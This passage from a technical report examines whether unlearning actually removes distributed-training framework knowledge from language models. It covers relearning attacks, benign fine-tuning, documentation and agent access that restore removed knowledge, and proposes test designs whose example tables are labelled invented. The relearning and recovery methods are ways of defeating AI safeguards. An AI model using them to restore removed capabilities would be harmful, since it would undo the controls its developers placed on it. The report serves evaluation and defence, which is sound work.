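Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the rapid recovery. Inside each layer, the lists of numbers that represent the forget set vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components and that relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

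share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × number of relearning steps),

where c is a constant and the variance is that of the component. By the time relearning has reversed 95 per cent of the change along one component, it has reversed only 3 per cent along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the representations before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change the minor ones. It works best with CIR, which Sondej and Yang proposed in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates rather than the representations. The table shows accuracy on test facts before and after retraining on the other facts. MLP Breaking, the base method in most rows, pushes the outputs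 of certain blocks in each layer away from their original values.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
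| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

This is a big improvement on the 2024 methods. With both techniques, retraining restored about 20 per cent of the original model's above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity, 4 per cent in biology and 14 per cent on event dates. These shares are measured against the original model's accuracy without retraining, so they aren't exactly Deeb and Roger's recovery rate. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.3 points. Most of the gain came from CIR, and MCU alone achieved little. If each test group had about 157 questions, the standard error of one score would be nearly 4 points, so the difference between 29.7 and 26.4 per cent in biology could be due to chance.

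Nobody seems to have tried these techniques on framework knowledge. The dominant components of framework text probably represent general Python and parallel computing, which developers want to keep, so avoiding those components might also protect those skills. MMLU can't show whether it does, because it hardly tests parallel programming.

A newer method scored excellently before retraining but much worse afterwards. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a model until its predictions on the forget set are spread over many possible tokens, then stop changing those predictions. Between these steps they repair the retained knowledge. Their composite score combines retained ability with two measures of forgetting. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set lowered it by 69 per cent on average, compared with 61 per cent for PDU, the strongest rival. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues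 acknowledge this weakness.

The relearning test on BLADE is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because the fine-tuning text contains the answers. Even a model that had never seen those answers would learn some of them, so the 69 per cent includes ordinary learning as well as relearning. The test also used one random seed, small models and facts about fictitious authors that the models had learned by fine-tuning. It gives no reason to trust BLADE to resist relearning, but it doesn't show how much of the knowledge remained in the weights. BLADE also stores all its changes in a LoRA adapter, and switching the adapter off restores the original model. Developers would have to merge the adapter into the weights before releasing the model.

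### When harmless text is enough

Deeb and Roger's attack requires a list of the removed facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning on public text about related subjects can also restore knowledge, even when the text doesn't contain the answers. They call this benign relearning.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model. They then had GPT-4 write general paragraphs about the organisms, software and other things mentioned in 15 test questions, and had a language model filter out any that contained an answer. Another language model graded the model's answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the harmless paragraphs, close to the original model's grade.

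The grades probably overstate the recovery. The unlearned model often wrote gibberish, so fine-tuning on any fluent English could have raised its grades. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing for a specific name. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model began to give the name Hermione Granger again, with a success rate above 70 per cent after the mildest unlearning and lower rates after deeper unlearning.

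The researchers traced the effect to associations between words in a small experiment with lists of first names, in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony". After the model had unlearned both names, they fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, the model produced "Mark" in every test after 17 fine-tuning steps. The rate was 97 per cent with five occurrences, 23 per cent with three, and zero with one.

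Fine-tuning on MPI and NCCL manuals could affect a restricted scientific model in the same way. These manuals explain all-reduce, process groups and how processes are mapped to GPUs, which also appear throughout framework code. A laboratory adapting the model to its own fluid-dynamics code would naturally fine-tune it on such manuals, and developers might do the same to repair parallel-programming skill after unlearning. The knowledge could therefore return without anyone trying to restore it. This is an inference from Hu and colleagues' results. Their name experiment suggests that common FSDP calls would return before a bug in one version of DeepSpeed, because the calls appear near "all-reduce" much more often.

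*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) questions whether the subject of the fine-tuning text matters most. It reports that text about the same people or things in a different format did not restore forgotten information, but text in the same format about different people or things did. If this holds for code, an MPI manual in English prose may be fairly safe, while Python programs that use MPI may be riskier because they look like framework scripts. A test should fine-tune on both.

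*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains benign relearning by how strongly an update on one text changes the model's predictions on another, but only for knowledge that the model learned by fine-tuning. Developers therefore can't use it to predict whether fine-tuning on an MPI manual would bring back knowledge from pretraining.

### A test with 200 framework facts

The following test adapts Deeb and Roger's design to framework knowledge. It uses 200 facts about interfaces and measured layouts. The untreated model knows all of them, and the treatment covers all of them. Evaluators divide the facts into five groups, or folds, of 40. They fine-tune the treated model on four folds (160 facts) and ask it about the remaining 40. They repeat this for each fold, starting from the treated model each time.

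One fold's 40 questions are too few to compare two models reliably. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or 7.9 points, so two models would have to differ by about 22 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using all five folds tests every fact once, for a total of 200 questions. This lowers the standard error to 3.5 points and the required difference to about 10 points. Comparing the models question by question should lower the required difference further. The five runs share much of their training material, so evaluators should also repeat them with different seeds.

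The facts must not give each other away. Framework developers name things consistently, so many obvious candidates fail this requirement.

| Candidate facts | Problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The FSDP settings `FULL_SHARD` and `NO_SHARD` | Each name suggests the other | Keep one |
| Megatron-LM's flags for the degree of tensor and pipeline parallelism | The two names follow one pattern | Keep one |
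| The fastest layouts for one model on 32 and on 64 GPUs | The first is a good guess for the second | Keep one |
| Memory per GPU at each ZeRO stage | Anyone can calculate it | Drop all of them |

Two hundred facts form 19,900 pairs, too many for a person to check. Evaluators can rank the pairs by similarity and have an engineer read the closest few hundred. They should then run the whole procedure on a filtered reference model, which never learned the facts. If that model does better on the test questions after fine-tuning on the other 160 facts, some of the answers can be inferred from those facts. Deeb and Roger made a similar check with the invented birth years. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2 per cent after fine-tuning, somewhat above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Part of the excess may come from reporting the best of many runs.

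Evaluators can find the leaking facts by repeating the fine-tuning run several times and looking for questions that the reference model gets wrong before fine-tuning but right afterward in most runs. They should replace those facts and check the new set the same way.

The model should write its answers, as in the other tests of framework knowledge, but a multiple-choice version is worth adding. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions, so using only one format could give a misleading result.

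Since 160 short facts contain very little text, evaluators should write each one in about ten forms, such as a question, a line in a script, a configuration file and an error log. They can then calculate a recovery score that allows for guessing:

corrected recovery = (treated − reference) / (untreated − reference),

where each term is a model's accuracy on the test facts after the same fine-tuning. If the treated model scores 74 per cent, the untreated model 80 and the reference model 10, corrected recovery is 64/70, or 91 per cent. A treated model that scored 14 per cent would have a corrected recovery of 6 per cent.

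### Three kinds of fine-tuning text

The 200-fact test simulates a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. A second experiment can simulate ordinary use by fine-tuning the same models on longer texts and then asking them all 200 questions.

| Fine-tuning text | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| General parallel code | MPI, OpenMP, CUDA and NCCL manuals and programs, including some in Python, without any framework names | Whether normal scientific use restores the knowledge |
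| Framework documentation | Manuals and scripts for the frameworks, without the passages that answer the 200 questions | Whether closely related text restores it |
| Unrelated code | Web pages, phone apps and games | Whether almost any fine-tuning restores it |

Fine-tuning on unrelated code is a control, but it is also a serious test of whether the removed knowledge comes back. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 unrelated examples.

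The documentation has to leave out the answers because a model fine-tuned on them may learn them from the text. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises fine-tuning tests on these grounds and recommends adding as little new information as possible. A setting deleted from a manual may still appear in a sample script, so evaluators should search the whole text for every name and value on the answer list.

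A separate fine-tuning run with the complete documentation shows how much text someone would need to make the model useful for distributed training again, regardless of whether it relearns the facts or learns them for the first time.

Evaluators should test each model after, say, 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, and plot accuracy against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The plot should include the treated model, the untreated model and the filtered reference model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) plots similar relearning curves for models with suppressed knowledge, new models trained to imitate them, and models trained on filtered data.

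### Reading the curves

These invented results are for framework documentation without the answers. The last two columns show two possible outcomes for the treated model.

| Tokens of fine-tuning | Untreated | Filtered reference | Treated, if suppressed | Treated, if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 8% | 31% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 9% | 62% | 10% |
| 1 million | 80% | 10% | 73% | 11% |
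| 10 million | 78% | 12% | 74% | 13% |

Before fine-tuning, suppressed knowledge can't be distinguished from removed knowledge. After fine-tuning on the same 100,000 tokens of text, the suppressed model answers 62 per cent of the questions correctly and the reference model only 9 per cent. Since the text doesn't contain the answers, the suppressed model must still have had them in its weights. If removal has worked, the treated model's accuracy stays close to the reference model's throughout fine-tuning.

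Both models learn from the complete documentation, so the test compares how fast they learn. Suppose the treated model reaches 50 per cent after 200,000 tokens and the reference model after 4 million. Needing a twentieth of the tokens suggests that the treated model's knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but doesn't prove it. The treated model may still understand sharding and pipelines, because the forget set left out the design ideas, and that could help it learn the names faster. The version without the answers is therefore more conclusive.

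Other patterns are possible.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The treated model recovers on unrelated code | The suppression is very shallow |
| It recovers on parallel code but not on unrelated code | Normal scientific use can bring the knowledge back |
| The treated and reference models improve equally on text without the answers | Some answers remain in the text, or the model can infer them |
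| The treated model learns more slowly than the reference model | The treatment has damaged the model or made it resist fine-tuning |
| The untreated model gets worse | The learning rate is too high or the training too long |

A treated model can't know less about the removed facts than a reference model that never saw them, so if it learns them more slowly, the treatment may have damaged its general ability to learn. Evaluators can check for this by teaching both models something unrelated, such as the interface of a new graphics library. If the treated model learns that more slowly too, its slow recovery is only weak evidence about its framework knowledge.

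Developers without a filtered reference model can make a rough substitute by writing documentation for an invented framework, with the same structure as the DeepSpeed manual but different names and values. If the treated model learns the DeepSpeed facts much faster than the invented ones, it probably still had some knowledge of DeepSpeed. The comparison is imperfect because real names may be easier to learn than invented ones. Running the same comparison on a model that predates DeepSpeed would show how large that advantage is.

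### What the test can miss

A treated model can also pass because evaluators tuned the attack badly. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they raised its accuracy to match that of the original model given the same fine-tuning. With a quicker search, the knowledge might have seemed removed when it was only suppressed.

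Longer training isn't always a stronger attack. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the model answered "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps but "Dolores Umbridge", another character, after 1,600. Evaluators therefore need results from many points in each run. Choosing the best point after seeing the test scores would exaggerate recovery, so they should choose the learning rate and training length on four folds and apply them to the fifth. With six learning rates, five folds and three models, the 200-fact test takes 90 short runs without repeats.

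Even a careful search may miss some suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger warn that fine-tuning on some facts might not reveal others if the model hides each fact in a different part of its network. Their experiment with frozen layers is somewhat reassuring, because fine-tuning still restored most of the answers. The model in that experiment had to block some people's birth years while retaining other people's, so it couldn't avoid the whole subject. But this was an artificial case, and a method designed to pass the test might hide facts more thoroughly.

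The 200 questions also measure knowledge of facts, not skill at running a training job. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, because it's hard to divide an ability into parts that reveal nothing about each other. For example, practice launching a Megatron-LM job teaches a model to read error messages and adjust memory use, which helps with DeepSpeed whether or not the weights still hold any DeepSpeed knowledge.

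Evaluators can still compare the treated, untreated and reference models by fine-tuning all three on successful Megatron-LM jobs, then giving them the code-completion and training-job tests for DeepSpeed. If the treated model launches 12 of 20 jobs and the reference model launches 3, the treated model probably kept some practical knowledge of DeepSpeed, even if it failed the questions about names and settings.

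## Testing what documentation and reasoning restore

A relearning test shows whether fine-tuning restores framework knowledge to a model's weights, but most users would never need to fine-tune. They can paste the DeepSpeed manual into the prompt, or let an agent download and read the Megatron-LM source code while it works. Because this material is public, a model could lose all its framework knowledge and still set up a training run almost as well as before. A model with good parallel-programming skill could also work out some of the missing ideas without reading anything.

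### Filtered models can still read

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without biothreat text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be answerable from memory by an expert, hard for a non-expert without the abstract, and trivial for anyone who had it. Each model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with a passage that contained the answer.

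The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version. Models treated with circuit breaking were worse at finding an answer, even in the passage they were given. This method retrains a model so that its internal states on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat papers and then supplied the passage, none of the defences worked.

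These questions test little more than reading comprehension, so a manual would probably help less with a training job than the result suggests. Setting up such a job requires combining dozens of facts from different pages, and one wrong setting can ruin it.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, since a person could use the same tool directly. This is less reassuring for distributed training. Anyone can open the Megatron-LM manual, but using it to get a training job working takes an engineer's time, and a user would hand that work to the model.

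### Unfamiliar libraries, with and without documentation

Studies of how code models use unfamiliar libraries give more direct evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested four models on four less common Python libraries. The models had to complete a program with one library call that produced a given output. Retrieved documentation raised the average pass rate by 83 to 220 per cent, depending on the library. However, the documentation contained the examples the researchers had used to make the tasks.

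They ran a fairer test on 133 functions of Ivy, a library that gives PyTorch, TensorFlow and similar libraries a common interface. This time the documentation contained a different example. Pass rates rose from 41–56 per cent to 66–83 per cent. Deleting the example raised all four models' pass rates further, to 78–84 per cent, because the models had often copied a usage that didn't suit the task.

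Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, chose two libraries that the models hardly knew, ndonnx for array operations and numba-cuda for writing CUDA programs in Python. When asked for exact function signatures, the best of three models got 0.2 per cent right for ndonnx and 7 per cent for numba-cuda. The models were therefore in much the same position as a filtered reference model. Zhang and colleagues then gave them the specification of every function a task required, so they did not need to search for anything. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, repeated the comparison with a partly different set of models.

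| Study | Model | Library | Solved without documentation | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | ndonnx | 23.4% | 52.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | ndonnx | 27.2% | 37.9% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-Plus | ndonnx | 34.9% | 56.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | numba-cuda | 16.0% | 25.0% |
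| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | numba-cuda | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | numba-cuda | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-Plus | numba-cuda | 52.4% | 56.7% |

Documentation always helped, but even with perfect documentation every model solved fewer than 60 per cent of the tasks. The models called functions that didn't exist, passed the wrong number of arguments or combined arrays of different shapes. In one case the specification required at least one input to a multiplication to be an ndonnx array, but the model passed an ordinary array instead.

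The numba-cuda rows are the most relevant to framework removal. Li and colleagues found that many of these tasks contained strong hints about CUDA in their wording and starter code, so the larger models solved about half of them with general CUDA skill. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models solved some tasks by writing equivalent code instead of using the library. A model that keeps its parallel-programming skill could likewise write its own replacement for a framework it no longer knows.

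When Zhang and colleagues added the source code of the required functions to the specifications, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on ndonnx barely changed, and its score on numba-cuda fell from 25 to 5 per cent. The model is small and may have lost track of the task in so much text. With four worked examples of similar tasks and no specifications, its numba-cuda score rose to 31 per cent.

Documentation can also be used as training data. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder write its own exercises from the ndonnx specifications, discarded those that failed when run, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. It then solved 48 per cent of the ndonnx tasks with no documentation in the prompt. The process took 16 hours on a server with eight A100 GPUs.

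### Agents that can read and run code

An agent can search a repository and test its own code. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with frameworks created since March 2024. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with Claude Code, an agent that uses the same model. The agent had the frameworks' documentation, source code and examples, and it could run programs. Both had to write functions for real projects that passed the projects' tests.

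| Kind of framework | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Code with all the material |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents for language models | 0% | 62.5% |
| Building agents | 5.8% | 38.5% |
| Making models run more efficiently | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Training by reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Average | 6.1% | 34.2% |

To achieve this improvement, Claude Code used 619,923 tokens per task on average, about 350 times as many as the model alone. Part of the gain came from the agent's design, because the same model, given the same material, reached only 18.5 and 17.5 per cent in two open-source agents.

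Reading helped least in the table's last row before the average, which is the row closest to distributed training. Jiang and colleagues also asked Claude Code to write whole projects with VeRL, one of the reinforcement-learning frameworks. It reproduced the overall structure, but data formats and settings didn't match between modules, and some code was written for the wrong execution order. The researchers then made small repairs, one error at a time, until the training pipeline ran.

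This result suggests that training frameworks are hard to learn from their documentation, but it doesn't show that ignorance caused the low score. A model that knew VeRL well might also have failed many of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

Documentation seems to make little difference when a model already knows the software. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tested four models on eight desktop applications, including Blender and GIMP. Access to the official documentation changed their success rates by between −1.9 and +1.4 percentage points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 291 runs in which files describing a code repository had no measurable effect on correctness. The agents failed because they implemented changes badly, which the files couldn't fix. So an untreated model will probably gain little from a framework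 manual, while a treated model could gain a lot, which would narrow the gap between them.

### The open-book test

None of these studies compares a model that lost its knowledge of a library with an otherwise identical model that kept it. The open-book test would make this comparison for framework knowledge by giving the same tasks, under four conditions, to a treated model, an untreated model and a filtered reference model.

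| Condition | What the model may use |
|---|---|
| No material | The task description |
| Manuals | The frameworks' official documentation, as files on disk |
| Full source code | The manuals and the complete repositories, with their example scripts |
| Source code and cluster | All of the above, and two servers with four GPUs each |

The first condition is hard to set up because an agent with DeepSpeed on its machine can open the source files or ask Python for any function's help text. Evaluators should keep the frameworks on a separate machine that runs the agent's script at most five times per task and returns only error messages. The same limit should apply to the second and third conditions. Otherwise the comparison would mix the benefit of reading with the benefit of running code, as happens in *KOCO-BENCH*.

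The manuals and the source code need separate conditions because they contain different information. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a written description helped a weak model only if it gave the purpose of the code or rules that the code didn't show. Such a description raised the model's successes from zero to three in three attempts on each of three codebases. The source code of Megatron-LM shows that a communication flag also changes how the framework accumulates gradients, even if the manual doesn't mention it, but the code doesn't show which layout is fastest on a given machine.

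The cluster has two servers so that the model can compare fast links inside a server with slower links between servers. The model may launch up to 20 jobs per task. It could also keep notes from one task to the next. Li and colleagues built a system that stores code that worked and lessons from code that failed, which raised scores by an average of 18.4 points over documentation alone. Users could share such notes with each other, so evaluators should run this condition twice, once with the notes cleared before each task and once with them carried over.

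Sixty tasks would be enough for a first attempt, with 20 each of code completion, diagnosis and small training jobs. Evaluators should choose tasks that the untreated model often solves without material and the filtered reference model rarely does, because results on other tasks depend on something besides framework knowledge. Three models, four conditions and five attempts per task would require 3,600 runs. If the 2,700 runs with material each used as many tokens as Claude Code did in *KOCO-BENCH*, the test would use about 1.7 billion tokens.

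For each model and condition, evaluators should record the share of tasks solved, the time taken and the tokens used. Two calculations make the results easier to compare:

tokens per solved task = average tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap with the material / gap without material),

where the gap is the untreated model's success rate minus the treated model's. These figures are invented.

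| Condition | Untreated solves | Treated solves | Gap closed | Tokens per solved task, untreated | Tokens per solved task, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 55% | 10% | – | 9,000 | 50,000 |
| Manuals | 58% | 40% | 60% | 103,000 | 250,000 |
| Full source code | 60% | 48% | 73% | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Source code and cluster | 76% | 70% | 87% | 500,000 | 800,000 |

In this example the removal looks excellent when the model has no material to consult, but on the cluster it lowers the user's success rate by only 6 points and increases token use by 60 per cent. If the gap stayed near 45 points in every condition, missing facts would not explain it. The treatment might have damaged the model's ability to read framework text, as circuit breaking did with biology text. Giving both models the manual of an invented framework would show whether the treated model can read new framework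 text normally.

### Reasoning from collectives to sharding

A model may recover some design ideas without being given any material. Sharding the optimizer state, for example, follows from the single fact that an all-reduce equals a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, which every MPI programmer can look up.

Suppose four processors train a 7.5-billion-parameter model with plain data parallelism. After the all-reduce, every processor applies the same Adam update to all the parameters.

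The all-reduce can be split into its two steps, a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. After the reduce-scatter, each processor holds the averaged gradients for a quarter of the parameters. Adam updates each parameter using only that parameter's own gradient, value and running averages, so the processor can update its quarter straight away. The all-gather can then distribute the updated parameters instead of the averaged gradients. All four processors end the step with the same parameters as they would with the unsplit all-reduce.

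But no processor has used the optimizer state for the other three quarters, so each can delete it. This is the first stage of ZeRO. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that it reduces memory from 120 GB to 52.5 GB per processor. If the model has Ψ parameters, the communication per step is

reduce-scatter of gradients (Ψ) + all-gather of parameters (Ψ) = 2Ψ,

the same as for the original all-reduce.

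The later stages extend the argument. Each processor needs averaged gradients only for its own quarter, so it can discard the others as soon as it has passed them on, which brings memory down to 41.3 GB. If the processors shard the parameters too, each has to collect the missing ones twice per step. Memory falls to 30 GB, and communication rises to

all-gather (Ψ) + all-gather (Ψ) + reduce-scatter (Ψ) = 3Ψ.

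For this model, that is 22.5 billion numbers per step instead of 15 billion.

Evaluators could measure how many hints a model needs before it thinks of splitting the all-reduce. They would first ask it to reduce memory per GPU without increasing communication. If it failed, they would point out that every GPU stores the same optimizer state. If it failed again, they would add that an all-reduce has two steps. A treated model that needs no more hints than the untreated one has effectively kept the idea, regardless of its score on questions about ZeRO.

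### Names, defaults and measurements

A model can't derive the name `SHARD_GRAD_OP` or the configuration key for a ZeRO stage from this reasoning. Without such names it can't use the frameworks from memory, but it could write its own sharded optimizer with NCCL or PyTorch's collectives. That optimizer would probably be slower than DeepSpeed and have more bugs, though it might be good enough for a modest training run.

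Default settings don't follow from the reasoning either. Rajbhandari and colleagues explain that frameworks combine many gradients into one buffer before sending them because large transfers use the network better. But the buffer takes memory, about 12 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model if it holds every gradient in 32 bits. A programmer can infer that some intermediate size must be best, but can find the value a framework uses only by measuring it or reading the source code.

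Layouts are similar. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes full sharding as inefficient on systems with slow links or with small batches. This is easy to predict from the extra 50 per cent of communication, but that figure does not show how slow the links must be before another layout performs better. The manuals give the names and many of the defaults, but the measurements have to come from a cluster.

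### Raising the cost and limiting what the model reads

The cost of reading is small, which weakens the argument that removal still makes help with training slower and more expensive. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 619,923 tokens that Claude Code used per task cost about $3.

A poor layout costs much more. Suppose a laboratory trains on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days at $2 per GPU-hour, or $1.44 million. If the layout makes the run 27 per cent longer, as FSDP's recommended settings did compared with Megatron's in the reranker test, the laboratory spends about $400,000 more. But 50 ten-minute trials on 64 GPUs would cost only about $1,100 and might well find a better layout. Removal is therefore expensive only if neither the user nor the model suggests such trials.

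The stronger reply is to combine removal with limits on which documents the model can access. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the model access to databases of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. A provider could similarly block the frameworks' repositories and manuals for most users and leave the frameworks out of the agent's working environment. Removal makes such limits more useful, because blocking the DeepSpeed manual achieves little if the model's weights still encode its contents.

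This works only if the provider runs the model, because anyone with the weights can supply any text they like. Users of a hosted model can also paste in pages themselves, so the provider would need a classifier on prompts as well as on web pages. That classifier would have the same problem with overlapping vocabulary as a pretraining filter, and would sometimes block an MPI tutorial or an NCCL error log.

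Even an accurate block would remove material that legitimate parallel programmers use. PyTorch's repository contains FSDP alongside the code that scientists use to run a small network on one GPU, so blocking the repository would remove both. Forecasters who train large networks on weather data would lose the frameworks' manuals. A fluid-dynamics programmer could no longer study how FSDP overlaps communication with computation to use the same technique in a solver.

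A general ban on reading would be far worse. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that 62.6 per cent of the Claude Code sessions it sampled involved documentation, as did 37.2 per cent of those with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Scientists would probably suffer more than most programmers, because many of them use specialised or in-house libraries that models have little knowledge of. In Li and colleagues' tests, documentation for one such library, ndonnx, raised scores by 21 to 33 points.

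Providers can hardly restrict the model's access to the cluster, because a scientific assistant routinely needs to launch and time jobs, for example to compare ways of dividing a simulation grid. The same permission lets it compare layouts for a training run. A provider could watch for jobs that train large networks, but that requires monitoring what users run and doesn't depend on what the model knows.

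Before adopting any limit, a provider should run the adjacent-skill tests with and without it, keeping the MPI, NCCL and CUDA manuals available in both cases. The provider should also run a few hundred ordinary parallel-programming documents through the limit and count how many it blocks. If it blocks the frameworks' manuals but also a tenth of the NCCL documents, scientists will encounter it regularly, while a determined user can still paste in the DeepSpeed manual under another name.
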